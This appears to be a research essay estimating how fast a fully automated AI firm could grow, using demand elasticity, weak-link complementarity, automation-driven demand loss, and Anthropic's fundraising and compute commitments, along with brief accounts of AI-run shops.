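Better AI would probably fix many of these mistakes. Andon Labs thinks Mona over-ordered because earlier orders had dropped out of its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Luna's forgotten policy looks like a similar problem. Better record-keeping would help with both, much as it helped Claudius stop selling below cost.

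Gullibility may take longer to fix, because it comes partly from the training that makes models helpful. It would also cost a large firm more, because a trick that works on one AI salesperson will probably work on all of its copies.

Better AI may do less about the shortage of customers, since even an excellent manager can't make a neighborhood want another candle shop. But Luna is still partly responsible, because deciding what to sell and when to give up is also cognitive labor. Without a comparable store run by a human, we can't tell how much of the shortage is Luna's fault. The motives behind the store make its losses even harder to interpret. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in it except to market Andon Labs. If so, the company may be willing to keep open a shop that an ordinary owner would have closed.

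Other limits came from outside the AI. A smarter Mona could place bakery orders on time, but the bakery would still set the deadline. Claudius couldn't pay suppliers because Anthropic wanted a person to check every purchase. Anthropic could lift that restriction once it trusts the model. Mona's $21,000 budget also left little room for a bad start.

An AI developer that automated itself would already have customers and billions of dollars in revenue, so these shops' lack of money is little evidence of how it would do. But its work would be much harder than shop tasks such as ordering bread, and people would have to keep doing whatever its AI could not do well enough. If AI does 90% of a company's cognitive labor, the same staff can handle ten times as much work. To grow beyond that, the company has to hire again, and Penrose's limit applies again. At Anthropic's ninefold growth in 2025, a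 company would reach that point in about a year. Automating 99% would delay it by only about another year.

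## How much would customers pay for nearly free cognitive labor?

Even if AI could do all of a company's cognitive labor, the company's revenue would depend on how much of that labor customers wanted and what they would pay for it. Customers already pay people for the same kind of work, so that spending is a natural starting point for an estimate.

### The wage bill for cognitive work

If world output is roughly $120 trillion a year, labor receives about two-thirds of it, or $80 trillion, at the 33% capital share used in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023). If a third of the $80 trillion pays for work that people could do remotely, the world spends about $27 trillion a year on cognitive labor.

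The remote share is a guess, and the least certain of the three numbers. Jobs that people can do from home tend to pay well, but they are rarer in poor countries, and many jobs are only partly remote (a nurse also writes notes and plans shifts). The total is $12 trillion if labor gets half of output and a fifth of its pay goes to remote work, and $40 trillion if labor gets two-thirds and half of that goes to remote work. Even the lower total is far more than today's AI revenue. The combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI at the end of October 2026 was about $131 billion, or half a percent of $27 trillion.

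The wage bill isn't a strict ceiling on revenue, because customers may want much more thinking when it is cheap. Hardly anyone pays a lawyer to read the terms of a phone contract, but many people might pay an AI a few cents to do it. Patel's suggestion that Google could spend $100 billion a year on its AI chief executive is an extreme example of this extra demand. A firm that sells finished products can also collect money that now goes to other companies' owners, and the world economy may grow.

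Current spending on cognitive labor is not a forecast of AI revenue, because customers who now pay an engineer $100 for an hour's work will not pay an AI $100 if they can get the same work for $10. If AI did all of the world's cognitive labor at a tenth of the current price, and customers bought no more of it than before, they would spend $2.7 trillion instead of $27 trillion. The revenue therefore depends on how much more they would buy at the lower price.

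### What a price cut does to revenue

Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity has the same value e at every price, then

quantity = k × price^(−e)

where k is a constant that sets the size of the market. Revenue is price times quantity, so

revenue = k × price^(1 − e)

A price cut raises revenue if elasticity is above one and reduces it if elasticity is below one. At an elasticity of one, the extra sales make up for the lower price, so revenue stays the same. The table gives the multiples for two price cuts.

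| Price elasticity | Quantity after a 90% cut | Revenue after a 90% cut | Revenue after a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times | 0.1 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |

If the market starts at $27 trillion, a 90% price cut would bring it to about $8.4 trillion, $27 trillion or $84 trillion, depending on how strongly demand responds to price. These are total sales for all suppliers of cognitive labor, and one firm would get only part of them.

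The formula gives implausible results if the price falls far enough. With an elasticity of 1.5, a 99% price cut would raise spending on cognitive labor to $270 trillion, more than twice current annual world output. Either output would have to grow enormously or the elasticity would have to fall as the price fell. Supply could also be a limit, since even a 90% cut would mean selling 32 times as much work, which would take far more compute.

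A firm facing a price elasticity of demand below one would have no reason to cut its prices, because a cut would leave it doing more work for less revenue. But rivals with similar AI may force it to.

### Measured elasticities

Researchers have begun to estimate the elasticity of demand for AI services, mostly using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter usage, compared models with different prices. Models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, an elasticity of about 0.06. If customers responded to a price cut in the same way, making AI 90% cheaper would reduce its revenue by almost 90%.

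Better models cost more and also attract more users, which hides much of the effect of price on demand. Demand for a cheap model that nobody likes doesn't show what would happen if a good model became cheap.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of price from that of quality by studying open models, which many companies can host and sell. Quality is largely the same across sellers of the same model. A simple comparison across models gave a price elasticity of 0.55. Comparing sellers of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08, and also allowing for lasting differences between sellers raised it to 1.11. The standard error on the last estimate is 0.22, so the true value could easily be 0.7 or 1.5.

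Even 1.11 is probably too high for the market as a whole. Some customers who respond to a seller's price cut are switching from another seller of the same model, which adds nothing to total demand. OpenRouter also routes some requests to cheaper sellers automatically. For these reasons, Demirer and colleagues see little short-run evidence of a Jevons paradox, in which a lower price for a resource increases its use so much that total spending on it rises.

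*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a higher figure, 1.42, but it comes from a simulated market in which the price of AI suddenly halves. The figure follows from the simulation's assumptions, so it is not evidence about real customers.

All the real measurements cover short periods, and demand usually responds more over several years, as companies find new uses and reorganize their work. In the published version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen roughly a thousandfold. Over the same years, the use of AI and the revenue of its leading developers rose enormously. The models also improved, so this growth does not by itself show that demand is very elastic. On OpenRouter, the average price customers paid per token stayed fairly stable during 2025, while the models they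 used got better. Customers were mostly buying better AI at about the same price, so Anthropic's growth is better evidence of demand for new abilities than of demand for cheaper thinking.

Demand also varies a lot between uses. Late in 2025, OpenRouter customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for work on search engine rankings but only $0.17 for translation. AI already translated well, so a better model added little. A fully automated firm's customers might likewise stop paying for improvements and look for the lowest price, for one task after another, once the AI is good enough.

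### When thinking is not the bottleneck

Many customers can't use much more cognitive labor without more of other inputs. Suppose a drug company's AI designs a thousand promising molecules a month, but its laboratory can test only ten. The company would pay well for better designs, but hardly anything for another thousand like the ones it has. The laboratory is a complement to the AI's work, which means that more laboratory capacity would make that work more valuable. Until that capacity grows, it limits what additional cognitive labor is worth to the company.

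The elasticity of substitution measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If it is below one, the inputs are strong complements, and even unlimited amounts of one cannot raise output beyond a certain limit.

Take an economy in which cognitive labor earns 30% of income and everything else earns 70%. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output relative to today is

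output = 1 ÷ (0.3 ÷ C + 0.7 ÷ P)

where C is the amount of cognitive labor and P the amount of everything else, both relative to today. If P stays at 1 and C grows without limit, the first term disappears and output approaches 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. Infinite thinking makes this economy at most 43% richer. With a share of 22%, which is what $27 trillion out of $120 trillion comes to, the limit would be 29%. Software makes up about 2% of American output, and by the same formula an infinite supply of it would add only about 2%.

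The standard Cobb–Douglas formula in economics has an elasticity of exactly one. Output is then C^0.3 × P^0.7 and has no upper limit, but each further gain takes much more cognitive labor than the last. With P fixed, a tenfold increase in output would take over 2,000 times as much cognitive labor.

The table compares the two cases, with today's output set at 100. Payments are what cognitive labor would earn in a competitive market, where each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output.

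| Cognitive labor | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Payments | Output, Cobb–Douglas | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 100 | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| 2 times | 118 | 21 | 123 | 37 |
| 10 times | 137 | 5.6 | 200 | 60 |
| 100 times | 142 | 0.6 | 398 | 119 |
| Unlimited | 143 | 0 | no limit | no limit |

For a seller of AI labor, what customers pay matters more than the cap on output. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers would get ten times as much thinking and pay less than a fifth as much in total. Most of the gain would go to whoever owned the scarce inputs, such as machines, land and the skills of people who do physical work. A firm without rivals could keep the price up by selling less, but then its sales would grow more slowly than its AI allowed. It could also buy the scarce inputs, but its growth would then depend on how fast it could build or acquire them.

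In the Cobb–Douglas case, cognitive labor's share stays at 30% as the total grows. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) works through a version in which cognitive and physical work each have a 50% share and AI cannot do the physical work for many decades. In this version, compute grows about 20% a year, which raises output about 10% a year, and the people doing physical work still receive half of all income.

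### Which case is more realistic?

Most economists who study the question think the elasticity is below one. Trammell and Korinek write that capital and labor are at least weak complements today, meaning an elasticity of one or less, and they treat Cobb–Douglas as an edge case when discussing how capital could drive growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labor. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that the perfect substitution of AI for human labor assumed in some models would take an elasticity far above existing estimates.

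Jones and Tonetti build their model around "weak links," tasks that limit output however well everything else goes. In the model, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if future automation follows the pattern of the past. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the large gains likewise come only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

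Jones also gives a historical example, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). A desktop computer today is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. The example shows that the cost of one input can fall enormously without changing economic growth much. It is a weaker guide to AI that can do all cognitive labor, because for most of those fifty years a person still had to decide what to compute and use the answer.

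*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists largely to how seriously they take weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects to Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.2 between tasks and argues that they assume automation will come too late. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The elasticity matters a great deal. In the example with a 30% share, unlimited cognitive labor raises output by 9% if the elasticity is 0.2, by 43% if it is 0.5 and by more than 300% if it is 0.8.

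Nobody has measured the elasticity between cognitive labor and everything else, which this example needs. The estimates for capital and labor are a rough proxy, since both categories include things that help people think and things that don't. They also describe modest changes from today's mix of inputs, not a hundredfold increase in one of them. Over time, extra thinking may let firms do more with the scarce inputs. For example, a better design can use less steel, and better planning can get more tests out of the same laboratory. So an elasticity of 0.5 seems a reasonable guess for the first few years, and a value closer to one for a longer period.

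Even a strict cap would leave a single company a lot of room to grow. A 43% rise in world output would be worth about $51 trillion a year, while Anthropic's revenue run rate of $81 billion is less than 0.1% of world output. Weak links could hold back an individual customer right away, as they do the drug company, but a firm of Anthropic's present size could still grow many times larger by finding customers who are short of cognitive labor.

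### Lost wages and lost demand

If AI replaces workers, those workers have less to spend, and the companies buying the AI may lose customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that competing firms would keep automating even if they all foresaw this.

In their model, N identical firms sell to the same customers. Each task costs a wage w if a person does it and a smaller amount c if AI does it, so automating a task saves s = w − c. The displaced worker replaces a fraction η of the lost pay through a new job or government support. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore removes

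ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

from the industry's sales. The firm that automates gets the whole saving s but bears only ℓ ÷ N of the loss, because its rivals bear the rest. It gains by automating whenever s is greater than ℓ ÷ N, even if s is less than ℓ and the firms as a group end up worse off.

The model also includes the cost of integrating AI into a business, which grows with each further task. If k measures that cost, each of the N firms automates a fraction (s − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k of its tasks, but their joint profit would be highest if each automated (s − ℓ) ÷ k. In the paper's example, the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3, workers spend half their income in the industry, and they recover 30% of lost pay. The saving per task, s, is therefore 0.7, and the industry's lost sales per task, ℓ, are 0.35. With a very large number of firms, each automates twice the fraction that would maximize their joint profit.

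When k is 1, the firms automate 70% of their tasks instead of 35%, and the industry's sales fall by about a quarter of its original wage bill. After integration costs, the firms' profits are exactly the same as before, despite very cheap labor. More capable AI makes the problem worse in this model, because each firm automates further to take sales from the others, but all of them end up with the same share as before.

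The result depends partly on the basic model's assumption that the firms' owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption and find that the problem disappears if owners spend at least a fraction ℓ ÷ s of their income on those products. In the example that is half, the same fraction as workers spend. They think owners are unlikely to spend that much, which may be right for a single consumer industry. It's less clear for the economy as a whole, because owners also invest. Money that a retailer saves on wages may pay for data centers, and the people who build them will spend their pay somewhere. The model also leaves out what happens to the money that firms pay for AI.

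*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite result because it includes saving and investment. When new kinds of work bring labor's share of income back up from about 40% to about 60%, households spend more and save less, so the economy builds up less capital and ends up producing slightly less. Neither model establishes how much owners would spend or how quickly, but together they show that the amount and timing of that spending matter more than the loss of wages alone.

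Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also assume fixed wages, a single industry and a single period. Letting wages fall reduces the excess automation but doesn't end it, and they expect that adding industries would increase the loss of demand. Adding periods could reduce that loss, because people retrain and find other jobs. If displaced workers eventually earned more than before, η would exceed one and firms would automate too little. A universal basic income would not change a firm's incentive to automate, but it would restore spending.

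The basic model also assumes that the industry produces as much as before and sells all of it at a lower price, so its revenue falls. That hurts a company with fixed debts, but a company whose suppliers also lowered their prices could still buy as much as before.

The effect is probably small during an automated firm's early growth. Suppose every dollar of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue displaced $5 of wages and nobody found other work. At $131 billion in revenue, workers would lose about $650 billion, under 1% of world labor income. According to the paper, displacement on the scale its model needs has not yet appeared. The effect would matter at revenues of several trillion dollars, especially for a firm so large that most of the lost customers were its own.

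### How fast customers adopt AI

*AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of American adults aged 18 to 64 had used AI by late 2024, faster early adoption than personal computers or the internet had. But using a chatbot costs individuals little or nothing, and letting it run a company's accounts is a much bigger step.

Spending is a better measure of how much work companies hand over to AI. The Atlanta Fed's *How much firms spending on AI and what will happen to headcounts* (2026) reports that American firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, or about $280 billion in total. If spending kept rising at that rate, 52% a year, it would take more than five years to reach $20,000 per employee, still well below an office worker's salary. For generative AI alone, the analyst Azeem Azhar estimates that customers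 outside China spent $110 billion in the year to June 2026 (from an interview in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*).

Anthropic's revenue has grown far faster than 52% a year, so if the survey is about right, much of that growth came from taking a larger share of companies' AI budgets. A run rate of $81 billion already equals 29% of what American firms expected to spend on AI in 2026, though Anthropic also sells abroad. Its share of customers' budgets can't rise indefinitely, and once it stops rising, revenue can grow only as fast as those budgets do.

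One reason for delay is that AI models must first be turned into usable products. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis write, in a passage quoted in *KI ist anders*, that the applications that do this are still at an early stage outside a few industries. An insurer, for example, needs rules about which claims a person must check and software that connects the AI to its claims records. It may also need a regulator's permission.

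A fully automated firm could shorten some of these delays. Its AI could write the software, move the records and train the customer's staff, for thousands of customers at once. It couldn't make a customer's board meet sooner or finish a one-year trial in a month. Some customers might be automated firms themselves and decide within hours, and new companies built around AI could take business from slow ones. That would speed up adoption even if established companies didn't change their habits.

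If prices fell 90% and the elasticity were 0.5, the whole market would be worth $8.4 trillion. A firm starting from Anthropic's October run rate would have to double its revenue nearly seven times to reach that size. This would take a little over two years at one doubling every four months, the combined pace of Anthropic and OpenAI in the first part of 2026, and more than five years at Anthropic's latest pace of one doubling every 9.5 months.

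### Would trillion-dollar revenue require general AI?

Early in 2026 Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, used revenue to predict when developers would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all cognitive work. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years and stood near $10 billion. On that trend it would pass $100 billion at the end of 2026, $1 trillion a year later and $10 trillion at the end of 2028. Larsen thought the leading company's revenue would be between $100 billion and $10 trillion when AGI arrived, because a company earning $10 trillion, about a tenth of world output, would have to be selling something that could do almost any job. On the trend, that put AGI between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. He was much more confident of the link between revenue and AGI than of the trend, which he expected to slow.

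Others on the forum where he posted this called the argument circular, because if a company can earn $10 trillion only by building AGI, predicting that revenue already assumes AGI. One critic compared it to seeing a puppy double in size in a few weeks, predicting that it will soon be bigger than a house, and concluding that it must be a mutant because only a mutant puppy could grow that big. A defender replied that everyone knows puppies stop growing, whereas AI could in principle do everything that people do in the economy. Another took the argument to be about speed, with revenue measuring how fast AI is becoming useful. On that reading, the rate of improvement so far is evidence about the future, whether or not people call the end point AGI.

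The circularity objection is correct that $10 trillion in revenue is not a separate reason to expect AGI. But past revenue growth is still some evidence, because that growth would have been surprising if AI were not becoming more useful. The main question is then how far to extend the trend, which the objection doesn't resolve.

One participant pointed out that Anthropic's compute would only about triple each year. To increase revenue tenfold two years in a row, it would have to more than triple its revenue per unit of compute each year. Others argued about precedents. Zoom and Moderna grew very fast during the pandemic and then stopped, while the chipmaker Nvidia kept doubling its revenue each year even after passing $100 billion, though AI drove that growth.

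Anthropic has nearly kept to Larsen's trend so far. At its August-to-October pace, it would end 2026 with a run rate of about $94 billion. But at that pace it would reach $1 trillion only around September 2029 and $10 trillion in the spring of 2032. To stay on the trend, it would have to double its revenue every 3.6 months throughout 2027 and 2028. It grew faster than that in early 2026, but for less than half a year.

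Participants also disagreed about whether earning so much revenue would require AGI. Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year without AGI, mostly by capturing spending that would otherwise have gone to other shops. One participant thought that AI only slightly better than today's could earn $10 trillion after spreading through the economy for a decade. A defender of Larsen's argument agreed, but said nobody could reach that figure by 2029 without AI that could replace professionals outright, because there would be no time to build products around weaker AI.

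Revenue depends as much on the AI's price as on its ability. At human wages, $1 trillion buys about 4% of the world's cognitive labor, perhaps little more than programming and customer service. At a tenth of those wages, a firm would have to do more than a third of today's cognitive labor to earn the same amount. To earn $10 trillion at that price, it would have to do nearly four times as much cognitive labor as the whole world does today. If the price elasticity of demand is one, customers would want ten times as much cognitive labor as they do today, and the firm would need a bit over a third of the market. If the elasticity is 0.5, the entire market would be worth only $8.4 trillion, so even a firm with AGI and no competitors could not earn $10 trillion.

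## How fast could the firm raise and reinvest money?

A firm has to pay for chips, buildings and machines before they earn anything. It can use its own profits or money from investors and lenders. Even if customers want everything it can sell, it can't build up capital faster than these sources allow.

### The growth of capital

Suppose a firm starts the year with capital K, meaning everything it has bought with past profits and investors' money. Its profit for the year is K times its return on capital. It puts part of that profit back into the business, and outsiders may add more money. Dividing the year's additions by K gives

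growth rate = reinvestment rate × return on capital + new outside money ÷ K

A firm that earns 60% a year on its capital and reinvests all of it grows by 60% a year, so its capital doubles in about 18 months. If investors also add new money equal to 40% of its capital each year, it grows by 100% a year and doubles in 12 months. If it raised no outside money and paid half its profit to shareholders, doubling would take 32 months.

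A 60% return is far above average. Owners of capital receive about a third of world output, so if the world's capital is worth three or four years of output, the average return is roughly 10%. At that rate, capital takes more than seven years to double, even if owners reinvest all their returns.

Returns also tend to fall as a firm grows, because it serves the most eager customers first and has to cut prices to reach the rest. The table shows a firm that starts with $100 billion and loses a quarter of its rate of return each time its capital doubles. For simplicity, the return stays constant during each doubling.

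| Capital | Return | Doubling time, profits only | Doubling time with outside money worth 40% of capital a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 60% | 18 months | 12 months |
| $200 billion | 45% | 22 months | 14 months |
| $400 billion | 34% | 29 months | 15 months |
| $800 billion | 25% | 37 months | 17 months |
| $1.6 trillion | 19% | 48 months | 18 months |

Using only its profits, the firm takes almost 13 years to reach $3.2 trillion, compared with a little over seven if its return stayed at 60%. With outside money it takes a little over six years, but investors might not supply that money for so long, because new capital earns less as the firm grows. When capital grows from $100 billion to $200 billion, yearly profit rises from $60 billion to $90 billion, so the second $100 billion earns only 30%. By the last row, new capital earns less than 10%, about what investors could get elsewhere,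 yet the firm would be asking them for at least $640 billion a year.

Returns can also rise for a while if the AI improves, since the same chips then do more valuable work. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure fell from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026. According to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026), only $2.4 billion of that half-year's spending went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to developing future models. Accountants record research as an expense, so a developer can report hardly any profit while reinvesting heavily.

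### What investors have supplied

In November 2026 Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), selling 980 million shares at $83 each. This was the largest IPO ever, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). SpaceX had set the previous record in June, when it raised about $75 billion. Before 2026 the record was $25.6 billion, which Saudi Aramco raised in 2019.

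Not all of the $81 billion went to Anthropic, because some existing shareholders also sold shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, described a smaller planned sale in which the company would sell 97% of the shares. At that proportion, it would have received about $79 billion before bankers' fees. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the offering and still had $131 billion on hand, so the sale would have brought its cash to about $210 billion. A year earlier, Epoch AI could find only about $100 billion raised by all the leading AI developers combined.

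OpenAI raised even more in a single private round. In February 2026 it announced $110 billion in new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the investment company SoftBank, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Amazon and Nvidia also supply OpenAI with compute, so some of their money will come back to them as sales. Such a deal gives a developer more compute, but it is weaker evidence of the company's value than an investment from someone who isn't also a supplier.

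OpenAI raised another $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion (Ehsan (2026), *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). Investors were still willing to fund the company, but they were bargaining over the price.

Much of the money for data centers comes from borrowing by the large cloud companies that own them. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) puts Amazon's 2026 bond sales at about $99 billion, Alphabet's at $80 billion, and Meta's and Oracle's at $25 billion each. Brill manages bond investments at Invesco, whose funds may hold some of this debt. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google, Alphabet's main business, also announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout.

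A broader Federal Reserve measure of debt related to advanced computing passed $680 billion by October 2026, up from $130 billion in all of 2023 (EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026)). 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, uses a narrower count and reports that cloud companies and data center developers had sold about $368 billion in bonds by late October. That was more than six times as much as a year earlier and accounted for about a third of the growth in bond sales worldwide. Amazon had become the world's fourth-largest bond issuer, counting governments.

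### How much more could markets supply?

These sums are very large for single companies but small compared with the world's savings. SIFMA's *Capital Markets Fact Book*, a yearly reference from the American securities industry's trade association, values the world's shares at $157.8 trillion at the end of 2025 and its bonds at $160.7 trillion. Companies sold about $574 billion of new shares that year, and all borrowers together sold $29.9 trillion of long-term bonds. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output, or about $30 trillion a year, in buildings, machines, software and other long-lasting assets.

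| Sum | Share of new issues in 2025 | Share of the whole market | Share of yearly world investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's offering, $81 billion | 14% of new shares | 0.05% of shares | 0.3% |
| OpenAI's February round, $110 billion | 19% of new shares | 0.07% of shares | 0.4% |
| AI-related debt in 2026, $680 billion | 2.3% of new bonds | 0.4% of bonds | 2.3% |

The first column is the most relevant to a firm that wants money soon. Most shares belong to people who aren't looking for a new investment, and a large part of each year's bond sales only replaces old debt. But new funding can grow quickly when investors are keen. Companies worldwide sold $568.8 billion of shares in the first half of 2026, 72% more than a year earlier (Investment Executive's *Global capital markets roar in first half* (2026)) and nearly as much as in all of 2025. Lenders have been just as willing. Brill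 notes that the extra interest large, creditworthy companies pay over government bonds was still below 0.8 percentage points in late November, despite all the new debt.

So a lack of money would probably not hold back a firm of Anthropic's present size if investors believed in it, but it would start to matter a few doublings later. Suppose a firm begins with $100 billion of capital, doubles it every year, and each year raises from outsiders an amount equal to 40% of the capital it had at the start of that year. It would need $40 billion from them in the first year and $640 billion in the fifth, more than all the new shares sold in 2025. In the ninth year it would add $25.6 trillion to its capital from all sources, which is most of what the world now invests in a year. Unless world output had grown enormously by then, the firm would have to slow down.

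*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* reached a similar result in 2025 by extrapolating how much money developers had raised, which it called reckless. Anthropic's total was growing 3.5-fold a year, which would take it to $270 billion in July 2027, $12 trillion in 2030 and $520 trillion in 2033, more than all the wealth in the world. The paper also warned that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI would together need more than 60% of American venture capital by mid-2027. The developers avoided that limit by raising money from suppliers and public markets. By November 2026 Anthropic had raised about $220 billion, far more than the $120 billion or so that the trend implied. But no source of outside money is larger than public markets, so a firm that kept growing at this rate would soon have to rely on its own profits.

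### Anthropic's compute commitments

Anthropic owns very little of the equipment it uses. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub. Landlords, cloud companies and chip lessors pay for the buildings and machines, and they can borrow the money because Anthropic has promised to pay them for years.

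Renting lets a firm's sales grow much faster than the capital equation suggests. By the time Anthropic's quarterly revenue reached $17 billion, it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money on top of what it earned. The equation still applies to the companies that own the equipment. Brill expects the large cloud companies to spend about $200 billion more than they take in during 2027 and to return to a surplus only by 2029.

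Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and the infrastructure that supports it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all of the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Press estimates range from $475 billion to $900 billion, partly because they cover different kinds of contracts and partly because Anthropic kept signing new ones.

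Some of the contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic must pay for a minimum amount of compute even if it uses less. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion under these contracts, though it pays only as they deliver the capacity (Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Some of its power and data center contracts last 20 years, and Anthropic pays the fuel costs, which have no cap. Its leases on equipment from the chip company Broadcom last only five years, so it will still be paying for some of the power long after it has replaced the chips.

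In June 2026, Anthropic's customers had firmly committed to spend about $10.8 billion, while Anthropic had committed to about $266 billion in purchases, not counting leases. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay according to use, and Kahn reports that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending, which narrows the gap in commitments but lowers what it earns on each token.

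By a rough calculation, Anthropic would collect about $344 billion by the end of 2030 if its revenue stayed at October's pace of $81 billion a year. That revenue and its $210 billion in cash would cover the $451.6 billion and leave about $100 billion for staff and everything else over more than four years. If revenue fell by half, Anthropic would be about $70 billion short of the $451.6 billion, before paying any staff.

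Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the same problem from the buyer's side. A developer must order compute years before it knows what customers will want. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of the scenarios it considers possible. A firm that plans this way will usually order less compute than it could have sold, and Anthropic says it has underestimated its needs in the past.

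A fully automated firm would have the same reason for caution. It might forecast demand better, and within hours it could switch idle chips to research or to making its own products. But research would not bring in money soon enough to pay next month's bill. To order compute at the pace of its most optimistic forecast, the firm would need a large cash reserve, suppliers willing to share the risk, or a willingness to go bankrupt if the forecast was wrong.

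### Market value is not cash

Anthropic's shares rose from $83 to $111.50 when trading opened, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion. They closed that day at $97.17, which valued it at $1.75 trillion. The drop of about $260 billion was more than three times what the offering raised, but it did not change how much cash Anthropic had.

Anthropic's value of $1.75 trillion at the closing price implies about 18 billion shares, so it raised its $81 billion by selling between 5% and 6% of the company. It could not sell the other 94% at the same price, because buyers would want a discount to buy that many shares and would wonder why the company was selling. A high market value still helps. A firm worth $1.75 trillion can raise $80 billion by giving new investors about 4% of the enlarged company, while one worth $200 billion would have to give them about 29%.

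A firm can also pay for acquisitions with its own shares. It creates new shares and gives them to the owners of the company it is buying, so the deal doesn't require much cash. If a firm worth $1.75 trillion bought a manufacturer for $250 billion this way, the manufacturer's owners would own one-eighth of the combined company. In January 2000, near the top of the dot-com boom, the internet provider AOL agreed to use its shares to buy the media company Time Warner, which had several times its revenue. AOL's shares later fell sharply, so Time Warner's owners would have done much better with cash.

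Buying a company is usually faster than building an equivalent one. A chip plant takes years to build, but a merger can go through in months if nobody objects. A merger increases the firm's capital but not the world's, and total output rises only if the new owner runs the business better. An automated firm might well do so by replacing expensive managers and engineers with AI, in which case it could afford to outbid other buyers.

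Acquisitions matter for the argument about AI takeover because that argument depends more on what assets a firm controls than on who built them. But the target's shareholders have to accept the offer, and they usually want more than the current share price. Regulators can also block a merger. The firm would have to convince sellers that its shares will keep their value, which gets harder as it buys more ordinary, slow-growing businesses.

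### What investors want in return

Brill reports that lenders have become more demanding about AI projects. They want faster repayment, more collateral and stronger protection in the leases, and they prefer finished data centers to ones still under construction. They also want more interest from borrowers they doubt, as Oracle found when it had to finance its expansion. These terms slow growth a little even when the money is available, because a loan that becomes available only on completion can't pay for the construction, and faster repayment uses up profit that the firm could have reinvested.

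If investors lose confidence in AI, they may lose it in every borrower at once. The Federal Reserve compares the current buildout to the telecom boom of the late 1990s, according to EconoTimes. The Bank of England puts the large cloud companies' total exposure at just over $4 trillion, including off-balance-sheet contracts. It also warns that circular deals between suppliers and customers can hide who bears the risk. Even a fully automated firm with excellent products could then find credit scarce for a year or two because other companies had built too much.

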